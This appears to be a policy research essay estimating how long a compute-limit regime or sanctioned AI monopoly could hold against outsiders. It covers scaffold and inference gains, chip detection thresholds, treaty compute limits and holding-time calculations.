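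Attackers may benefit more than defenders from extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports tests in which success at offensive security tasks rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more than 100 tool calls on the defensive tasks and still levelled off at a lower score.

### What a better scaffold can do

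Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra's best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

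Those two scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons. With both runs at the highest setting, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, while the cost of the test fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. Astra scored 96.7% with the better memory even when ARC Prize turned its extra reasoning off. The improvement therefore came from letting the model reuse its work, and it took less compute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described a similar effect with the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol.

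Outsiders could build this kind of memory for any model whose weights they hold, because they would control all the software around the model. An inspector who tracked only compute would see nothing unusual. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the improvement may not be as large in less clearly defined work.

One person can also build a scaffold that beats the best individual models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving puzzles made of coloured grids. It asks three companies' models for up to 29 solutions, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and choose two answers to submit.

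When ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026, Land's system had solved 72.9% of the puzzles in the verified test, and the next-best entry had solved 54.2%. His system cost $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, had scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, so Land's system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost. Some of that money went on failed requests to the companies' servers. Land adds that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. A scaffold like his may give outsiders a capability some months before they could train a model that has it without one.

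Land paid for access to closed models, and a sanctioned project could withdraw that access. But open models can also do well in a good scaffold. The first-place entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* used a small open-source model that plays each game by writing and running Python code. It competed only against other open-source entries, so we can't tell from its win how close it came to the best closed models, or how much the scaffold helped.

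### Where the gains stop

Repeated attempts help less when nobody can tell which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether it was right, and 9.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a real user, who would have to know which answer to trust, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer was correct. Land's judges solved only seven more of the 167 items in his public test than a majority vote did.

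The largest savings in Villalobos and Atkinson's table are more relevant to cyberattacks than to biology, because attackers who rehearse against a copy of their target's software can see at once whether they have broken in. Someone designing a pathogen would need laboratory work to check each promising design, and could not run a million such checks.

However, models can still fail at problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AI systems one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

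By late October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. It shows that other people or methods could solve some of the problems Astra failed, but not that Astra would have solved 17 with a larger budget.

Some tasks remain out of reach however often a weak model tries, because its chance of success on each attempt is zero. On one of Land's puzzles, all 29 solutions were wrong. On AISI's simulation of a long network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before using up its budget of 100 million tokens, while newer models got much further. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more often, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens.

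Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in two open-weight models that OpenAI released together. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. On a hard scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On an easier customer-service test, the smaller model gained more.

Running many agents does not replace one long attempt, at least on some tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but by less than three points on FrontierMath. The newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath with a split budget.

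Any limit measured today may also change. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levelled off in every half-year he examined, but newer models could generally use more tokens before it did.

### Chips for a month of work

The number of chips that outsiders need depends on the model and how fast they want it to work. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that producing one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, N includes only the parameters used for each token.

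Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, so that each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Chips are usually less efficient when they generate text than when they train a model, so assume they reach 10% of an H100's peak speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip then produces

10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens a second

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, one chip supports ten agents, so 1,000 agents need 100 chips. The model must also fit in memory. If each copy needs 16 chips, as in the earlier example of a stolen model, 1,000 agents need seven copies, or 112 chips.

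Over 30 days, the agents would write about 130 billion tokens and use 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute that trained GPT-5. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the month would cost about $160,000, or $160 an agent. Agents also have to read files and the results of their own actions. If that raised the compute fivefold, they would need about 560 chips. That is still far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model, and the copies could run in different buildings.

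Outsiders need many more chips if they use inference compute to make up for a weaker model. If each task takes 25 times as many tokens, the work of 1,000 agents needs about 2,500 chips. The 66,000 hidden chips assumed earlier could then do the work of only 26,000 agents, down from about 660,000. That is plenty for planning a few attacks, but the reduction is a serious handicap for a group that wants to automate AI research and also needs chips for experiments.

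These costs will probably fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that although users pay for inference every time they use a model, the price of reaching a given capability drops rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both figures cover the same chips, each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

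### Putting the gain into the formula

The simplest method is to divide C by E, the factor of training compute that extra inference and a better scaffold replace. With L for leaks, the waiting time becomes

T = ln(C/(L × E × A)) / ln(g)

An E of 3 shortens the wait by 0.8 years for a large state at g = 4 and by 1.6 years for outsiders with only hidden chips at g = 2. An E of 100 shortens it by 3.3 and 6.6 years, respectively.

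The right value of E depends on how the estimator found C. If C comes from a model that showed the dangerous capability only after long reasoning in a good scaffold, C already includes most of the gain, and E should be close to 1. If C comes from a test with a small token budget, a value between 3 and 10 is reasonable for most tasks. Larger values make sense only where outsiders can check answers easily and a model sometimes succeeds. These values are judgements, since nobody has measured E for a dangerous capability.

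The efficiency rate, g, can include the same gain. Catch-up rates measured since 2023 already reflect reasoning models, so an estimator who uses the rate of 8 for an open project and then adds a factor of 10 for reasoning would count that gain twice. E should cover only what outsiders could gain by spending more than the developers did in the tests behind that rate.

Dividing C by a constant doesn't work when the smaller model cannot do the task at any budget. Ruiloba Portilla considers whether someone could run a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP long enough to match one trained with 10²⁷. That would require an E of 1,000, and he thinks the flattening curves make it less likely. An estimate that assumed an E of 1,000 for every task would predict that the regime fails years too early.

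The formula also fails when outsiders already have a model that is nearly good enough, because a better scaffold could give them the capability in a week, without waiting for training to become cheaper. Tests of open-weight models before the regime begins should therefore use the best available scaffold and the largest budget that outsiders could afford.

Finally, a group may gain the capability for a few uses without being able to use it widely. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that open-weight models will matter somewhat less if capability comes to depend more on compute at the time of use. A group with few chips could not often run a downloaded model at full strength. This limit offers little protection against a pandemic virus, since one success may be enough. If a capability is dangerous only at scale, the estimator must estimate separately when outsiders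 will have enough chips to use it at that scale.

Outsiders may be able to make some of the gain permanent. They could have a model solve problems slowly, keep the solutions that pass a check, train a model of similar size to produce them directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this cycle exist, partly because he estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests has been falling by a median of about 73-fold a year, but he cannot tell from his data whether companies are doing it. The cycle does involve training, so a cap could restrict it if the runs were large enough for inspectors to find.

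## How low a compute limit can go and still be enforced

Governments set a compute limit in FLOP, but they want to limit capability. If g is 3, a training run just under the limit next year can produce a model that would have taken three times the limit this year. To keep blocking the same models, governments have to divide the limit by g every year, and inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters of chips. Eventually the limit reaches the *breakdown point*, the size of run or cluster below which governments can no longer enforce the rule.

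### The limits in the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for a general halt, but a monopoly could apply the same limits to everyone outside the sanctioned project. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, submit their code and data for review, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree before such a run starts. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect.

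These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they considered dangerous, to leave room for better methods.

Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing if they don't know it exists, so the treaty also limits hardware. Within 120 days, each country must register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. The registration rule gives less protection to the limit on further training of existing models,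 which an unregistered cluster of this size could reach in under 11 weeks on the drafters' assumptions.

The treaty's technical body can change these figures immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the US and China, each with a veto, so either could block every reduction. The two could instead agree at the start on a schedule of yearly reductions, but they would have to settle on a value of g, which researchers have not managed to do.

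### Thresholds in existing law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, among other things, but neither bans training above its threshold. The compute estimates given earlier put GPT-5 above the EU threshold but below California's, and Grok 4 above both.

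Suppose governments banned training above each figure and never lowered the limit. Suppose also that training a model with the dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, somewhat more than the 3 × 10²⁷ extrapolated earlier for the largest recent run. The table shows how long it would be until a developer could train such a model within each limit.

| Fixed limit | Time at g = 3 | Time at g = 10 |
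|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's figure) | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's figure) | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the treaty's ban) | 7.8 years | 3.7 years |

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its law, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training consistently produced a stronger model. Developers now depend much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training.

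Lowering the limit steadily each year would not protect against a sudden algorithmic improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at g = 3. A similar discovery could make a limit obsolete before anyone had lowered it.

### How small a cluster inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that owners have hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable as limits fall, because inspectors can shut down a monitored site as a last resort and governments can track or halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as clusters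 shrink.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so the site stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test, but missed all four smaller ones.

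Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they still capture only the outside of a building and need permission to fly over it. Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Worldwide, there are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, an estimate that probably misses some, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100s would draw. Many other businesses also use that much power around the clock. Inspectors would need help from electricity companies, which a hostile government could block. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for a wide search.

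Sales records, company documents and informants depend less on what a building looks like. Epoch AI's ownership estimates, described earlier, account for most of the world's AI chips, while its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15%. But small sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might talk.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *If Anyone Builds It* is more optimistic about detecting hidden sites on that scale, because a secret site with its own diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day for 10,000 chips, and inspectors could notice the deliveries.

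The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also covers only specialised AI chips and doesn't account for legal and political obstacles. Still, Scher and colleagues give similar figures. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

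The treaty's limit of 16 is therefore about 600 times lower than the smallest cluster size that satellite images can reliably reveal. Member governments would have to enforce it at home through sales records, compulsory registration and police work. Foreign inspectors could follow up tips, but the treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a government wanted to hide a cluster of a few hundred chips, detecting it would depend almost entirely on spies and whistleblowers.

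Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits on cluster size closer to what satellites can find. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit ten times higher. But both allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP. If a dangerous capability initially required 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, better methods would bring it within that limit in about 18 months at g = 3 and eight months at g = 10.

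### What the breakdown point does to the holding time

For outsiders who have only hidden chips, the breakdown point limits A, the largest training budget they can gather. The 66,000 hidden chips assumed earlier could perform 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if they all worked on one run. If inspectors would find any site with more than 10,000 chips, a year-long run at a single hidden site could use at most 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At g = 2, that reduction adds 2.7 years to the holding time. Research summarised by MIRI finds that small sites linked together could exceed current limits at extra cost, so this protection is incomplete.

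The next table starts from the same target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and shows how long it will be until each cluster could train the dangerous model with a year of computing. It assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation throughout. The gaming card has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a fifth of an H100's.

| Hardware running for a year | FLOP | At g = 2 | At g = 3 | At g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
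| 100,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 years | 5.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 12.0 years | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10²³ | 14.6 years | 9.2 years | 4.4 years |
| One gaming card | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 20.9 years | 13.2 years | 6.3 years |

At g = 3, a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably becomes dangerous after 3.4 years, nearly six years before an unregistered cluster of 16 chips does. During that period, enforcement depends entirely on other ways of finding chips. At g = 10, the period starts after 19 months and lasts less than three years.

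The dates also depend on the target. If the dangerous capability needs only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every date comes 2.1 years sooner at g = 3 and one year sooner at g = 10. Outsiders who start from an open-weight model that needs only the last 5% of its training would reach the target 2.7 years sooner at g = 3 and 1.3 years sooner at g = 10. The last row is the roughest because it counts only operations. A gaming card has far less memory than an H100, which would make it hard to train a large model on one card. If the card did only a tenth of an H100's work, as assumed earlier, its date would be about eight months later at g = 3 and four months later at g = 10.

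### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so the treaty's present limit would mostly affect companies, universities and governments. It would affect some that do no AI work, because the limit is based on a cluster's speed, whatever its purpose. Every supercomputer would have to be registered, including those used to forecast the weather.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, the size of one ordinary AI server. Further cuts would affect small laboratories and film studios, and eventually gamers. If governments lowered the limit threefold every year from the start, it would fall below a single H100 in two and a half years and below a single gaming card in four years. They use the same threefold rate to argue that, if research continued, any regime short of a draconian one would survive only a few years.

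The table puts the gaming card at 13.2 years because it assumes the limit isn't lowered in advance. Today a year of computing on 16 H100s falls short of the assumed target by a factor of 25,000, and governments could wait until most of that margin is gone before restricting smaller computers. Waiting would spare ordinary users for years, but it would be risky because nobody knows the target precisely and a sudden improvement in methods could use up the margin at once.

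Some critics think compute limits would eventually have to cover personal computers. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher cited elsewhere) argues this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that about 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computation would have cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware ten times more expensive might delay such training by only a decade. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, though he says he is uncertain.

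Better hardware brings the dates forward. If gaming cards at a given price doubled in speed every two and a half years, such a card could train the dangerous model after 10.5 years at g = 3, rather than 13.2, and after 5.6 years at g = 10.

Supporters of limits reply that governments can slow both trends by stopping chipmakers from selling faster consumer hardware and by reducing g through the research bans described earlier. With hardware frozen, g = 1.5 would postpone the gaming card's date to 36 years. Some supporters think such measures could delay it for more than a century. That would require g to stay below about 1.16, meaning the compute requirement would fall by less than 14% a year. A g of 1.16 is well below the lowest rate suggested earlier for outsiders with few chips, and one discovery on the scale of the Transformer would shorten the delay by more than a decade.

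The delay would at least give governments time to develop better controls. They could require powerful chips to run only approved programs, as phones and games consoles often do already. Critics answer that people who dislike the restrictions on phones and consoles can buy an unrestricted computer instead, and would lose that choice if the law covered every fast machine. The calculations used to train AI are also useful for graphics, engineering and science, so regulators would have to approve a lot of harmless software.

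The technology for secure remote monitoring of AI chips isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop, and another one or two to fit to existing chips if governments are already tracking those chips. Gaming cards would be harder to refit because nobody has a register of who owns them.

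## Worked estimates of the holding time

The estimates below keep the previous section's target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest public estimate for any model. The target is purely an assumption, since nobody has published how much compute it would take to train a capability that would justify a monopoly. The estimates also assume that an H100 performs 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year, as before, and that the outsiders have a constant stock of chips and get nothing from the project.

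### Waiting for a one-year run

The table extends the previous section's waiting times for a one-year run to slower and faster rates and to a million chips.

| H100-equivalents in one run | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 1 million | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |

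The rate of 1.5 is an assumed value for a world in which governments successfully restrict research. The other rates are the usual baseline, the central value for catch-up progress since 2023, and Scher's forecast.

With a million chips, outsiders could start at once and finish in about five months. Every membership considered earlier, except the one that nearly everyone joins, left at least about 2 million chips outside. If the outsiders pooled those chips, hardware limits would delay them only by the length of the training run. The rest of the table therefore applies mainly to outsiders who have only hidden chips, or to larger groups that can't agree to pool their chips.

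### When to start the run

The holding time ends when the run finishes, so a one-year run adds a year to each wait in the table. But outsiders can choose how long to run their chips. They can start early with poor methods and need a long run, or spend more time waiting for better methods and need a shorter one.

Let r be the FLOP that their chips perform in a year and L the length of the run in years. Assume that they keep the same methods throughout the run. They can start once the requirement has fallen to rL, so they finish after

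F = ln(C/(rL)) / ln(g) + L

Making the run slightly longer lets them start earlier by 1/(L × ln(g)) years for each year they add. This is worthwhile as long as they save more waiting time than they add to the run. The two are equal, and F is lowest, when

L = 1/ln(g)

The best run therefore lasts 2.5 years at g = 1.5, 0.91 years at g = 3 and 0.43 years at g = 10. If the chips could already finish the run in less time, the outsiders should start at once.

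With 10,000 chips and g = 10, the outsiders would need 39.7 years to train the model with today's methods. After 1.96 years of progress, they would need only 0.43 years, so they would start then and finish after about 2.4 years in total. If they instead started as soon as the run would take one year, they would finish after 2.6 years.

| H100-equivalents in one run | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
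|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0 years | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 9.3 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 million | 0.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |

These finishing times assume that the outsiders know g and C well enough to choose the right moment, but a poor choice delays them only slightly. At g = 3, a one-year run is close to the best length and finishes less than two days later than the best run would.

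AI companies face a similar choice. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a developer who wants the most computation for its money by a fixed date. The best run lasts about 3.55 years if hardware gets cheaper and nothing else changes, and about nine months if budgets also grow. Outsiders under a monopoly could not buy better chips every year, so they would mostly be waiting for better methods.

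*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* derives the same rule for hardware and tests Epoch's limit against real training runs. One reply to that post defends a limit of about a year but accepts that companies mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A secret group has no market share to lose, but it might still prefer a shorter run than the formula suggests, because inspectors would have longer to find a cluster that runs for two and a half years, and some of the chips would fail.

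The regime of the US and its allies left 2.2 million chips outside it. If a large state put a tenth of them into one run and g was 4, the central rate for such a state facing a secretive project, the run would finish after 1.4 years. If it used all of them, the run would finish after just over two months.

### Shortcuts and changing stocks

A tenfold saving from leaks or extra inference has the same effect on the formula as ten times as many chips. Outsiders with 10,000 chips would finish at the time the table gives for 100,000. The saving shortens the wait by 5.7 years at g = 1.5, 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10, or eliminates it if less than that remains.

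The stock's yearly growth factor multiplies g. With 10,000 chips at g = 3, the wait for a one-year run falls from 3.4 years to 2.1 if the outsiders double their stock every year, and rises to 4.2 if a fifth of their chips fail every year. Failures matter much more when methods improve slowly. At g = 1.5, the same failure rate lengthens the wait from 9.1 years to about 20, and the outsiders would never catch up if a third of their chips failed every year.

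Smuggling is likely to add a fixed number of chips a year, not a fixed percentage of a group's stock, so a small group can grow very quickly. Suppose that tracking reduced the leak to 0.5% of new supply, or about 165,000 H100-equivalents a year, and one group received them all. A group that began with 10,000 chips would have about 150,000 after ten months. At g = 3, it could then start a one-year run two and a half years sooner than with its original stock. Even if a regime counted existing chips carefully, a leak of this size would remove most of its protection.

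### Counting the same gain twice

Measured rates of catch-up progress already include some of the shortcuts, so it is easy to count them twice. For example, researchers usually record a distilled model's training compute without counting the compute used for the larger model it was distilled from. Ho explains in his article for Epoch AI that this omission makes the saving from distillation look like a large gain in efficiency.

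Reasoning models raise the same problem. Suppose that researchers measure a rate of 10 a year over two years, but that it would have been about 3.2 without a one-off tenfold gain from reasoning. With 10,000 chips, an estimator could reasonably calculate the wait for a one-year run in either of two ways:

- Use g = 10 and no separate factor, which gives 1.6 years.
- Use g = 3.2 and a single tenfold saving, which gives 1.2 years.

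The first assumes that similar gains will continue, while the second assumes that outsiders get one such gain immediately. Using g = 10 and the tenfold saving together gives 0.6 years, which is too short because it counts the same gain twice.

Progress after pre-training can cause the same error. Ho lists an informal estimate from Anthropic, published without explanation, that better post-training is worth a factor of 3 a year. Multiplying this by the baseline of 3 for pre-training gives 9, close to Ho's own guess of 10 for all training. Multiplying that 10 by 3 for post-training counts post-training twice and gives 30, which cuts the wait for 10,000 chips from 1.6 years to 1.1.

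Some errors make the holding time look too long instead. The low rates suggested earlier for outsiders with hidden chips already account for how little compute they have for experiments, so reducing those rates again for that reason would count the handicap twice.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting case, 10,000 chips at g = 3 with no shortcut, finishes after 4.3 years.

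| Input | Worse case for the regime | Finish | Better case for the regime | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rate | 10 | 2.4 years | 1.5 | 9.3 years |
| Target | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 years | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.4 years |
| Chips in one run | 100,000 | 2.3 years | 1,000 | 6.4 years |
| Leaks and inference | tenfold saving | 2.3 years | no saving | 4.3 years |
| Change in the stock | doubles every year | 3.1 years | a fifth fails every year | 5.2 years |

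The stock figures assume a one-year run and ignore changes during it.

Varying the efficiency rate, g, produces the widest range of results, and most of the difference comes at low values. With 10,000 chips, raising g from 1.5 to 3 brings the finish forward by five years. Raising it from 3 to 10 brings it forward another two years, and from 10 to 20 only about six months. For a government planning a monopoly, it therefore matters far more whether outsiders with few chips could manage 3 or only 1.5 than whether catch-up progress is nearer 10 or 20 a year, which researchers have debated at length.

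A tenfold error in the target shifts the wait by 2.1 years at g = 3, whatever the gap. The difference between the waits at g = 3 and g = 10 grows with the gap, and exceeds 2.1 years only when the gap is more than about 80-fold. For smaller gaps, an estimator unsure which of those two rates applies would learn more by estimating the target more precisely than by settling the rate.

All these figures also assume that g stays constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which compute for experiments is the only input to research, so better methods arrive more slowly when that compute stops growing. In the model, recent algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year.

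To see how much this could matter, suppose that research compute has grown 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for all computing capacity, and then stops growing. If progress in methods had kept pace with it at 3.5-fold a year, the reduction in the compute requirement after t years would be

(1 + nt)^(ln(3.5)/n), where n = ln(2.6)

The requirement would fall 2.4-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the fifth. The outsiders with 10,000 chips would wait about 16 years for a one-year run, compared with 2.9 years if the requirement kept falling 3.5-fold a year. Even the 16-year estimate assumes that they benefit from all the research compute the world uses today.

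Sixteen years is an extreme result. The paper calls its central assumption contestable and rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by themselves. Barnett's list of innovations also suggests that researchers can find many good methods with very little compute. Still, assuming a constant rate may be too pessimistic about a regime that lasts more than a few years.

### An example with ranges

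A single estimate doesn't show how much the inputs could vary together. The following example considers a secretive project that nearly every country has joined, and assigns probabilities to a few possible values of each input. These probabilities are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

- The target is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (25%), 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (50%) or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (25%).
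- Outsiders can put 1,000 hidden chips (25%), 10,000 (50%) or 100,000 (25%) into one run.
- The efficiency rate is 1.5 (25%), 2 (50%) or 3 (25%), the range given earlier for outsiders with only hidden chips.
- Leaks and extra inference together save a factor of ten (50%) or nothing (50%).
- The inputs are independent, the stock is constant, and outsiders choose the best moment to start.

There are 54 combinations. We calculate the finishing time for each and add up the probabilities.

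| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Outsiders finish within five months | 19% |
| The monopoly holds for more than three years | 58% |
| The monopoly holds for more than five years | 42% |
| The monopoly holds for more than ten years | 6% |

The median is about four years, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from five months to nine and a half years. Using the most likely target, number of chips and rate, with no shortcut, gives 6.2 years. That figure leaves out the nearly one-in-five chance that the regime fails almost immediately because the outsiders already have enough compute when it begins.

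The example leaves out theft of the finished model. If the project has the dangerous model from the start and faces a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance of holding for more than three years falls from 58% to 42%, and the median holding time falls from four years to 2.9. Outsiders who automated their research might also progress much faster. If g were 10 in every case and nobody stole the model, the median would be 1.9 years, and the chance of holding for more than three years would be 19%.

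Treating the inputs as independent probably makes the result look more certain than it is. If a capability turns out to be easy to train, an open-weight model may nearly have it already, so a low target and a large shortcut are likely to occur together. This correlation would make both very short and very long holding times more likely.

### Starting from the time needed

*AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, reverses the calculation by having governments choose how long a skilled and well-funded group should need to reach dangerous capabilities, then set limits on models and chips to match. It borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. If governments allowed a more capable model to remain in use, they would have to allow fewer chips.

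The proposal recommends planning for a monopoly of two to three years, so that it is likely to hold for at least one. Its author believes that AI systems able to improve themselves without human help are one or two years away, and so favours destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6.

For the target assumed here, the finishing-time formula gives the largest stock of chips that outsiders could hold without finishing within three years. This limit is about 130,000 chips at g = 1.5, 44,000 at g = 3 and 2,500 at g = 10. Satellite images can reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 chips, so inspectors would need other ways to enforce the 2,500-chip limit.

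A three-year plan may not provide the intended margin. Suppose governments expect g = 3 and let 44,000 chips escape their control. If g turns out to be 10, the outsiders finish after about 21 months. If the target is also ten times easier than expected, they finish after nine months.

### Published estimates of how long restraint could last

Published estimates range from a few months to decades. Barnett's is among the most cautious. He claims that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. He considers a ban on training above a fixed compute limit. If training a dangerous model takes only five times that limit, the ban works for less than 18 months at g = 3 and about five months at g = 60, the ends of the range he cites. He also warns that governments may discover the danger level only after someone has passed it, so they cannot count on a large margin.

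Scher and colleagues estimate how long other developers would take to catch up, depending on which countries pause. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching the present frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer anyone would need to reach superintelligence.

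They hope their full treaty could last for decades, if necessary. For outsiders with 10,000 chips to need 20 years to reach the target used here, g would have to stay at about 1.2. If inspectors could enforce the 16-chip limit, a g of 1.7 would be low enough. Their hope therefore depends on research bans that work very well or on inspectors who can find very small clusters.

Carlsmith guesses that the holding time would be at least a few years, assuming a large coalition controls most chips and lowers its compute limits as methods improve. His catch-up times for a rogue group with 10% or 1% of the leader's compute assume a rate, g, of roughly 2.8. At g = 10, they would be less than half as long. He thinks a pause lasting decades could fail because research is hard to check.

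Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of "an extra year or two". According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, followers close a fourfold gap in one year and a 16-fold gap in two, so his "year or two" fits a leader with a moderate advantage better than a monopoly that has left its rivals with few chips.

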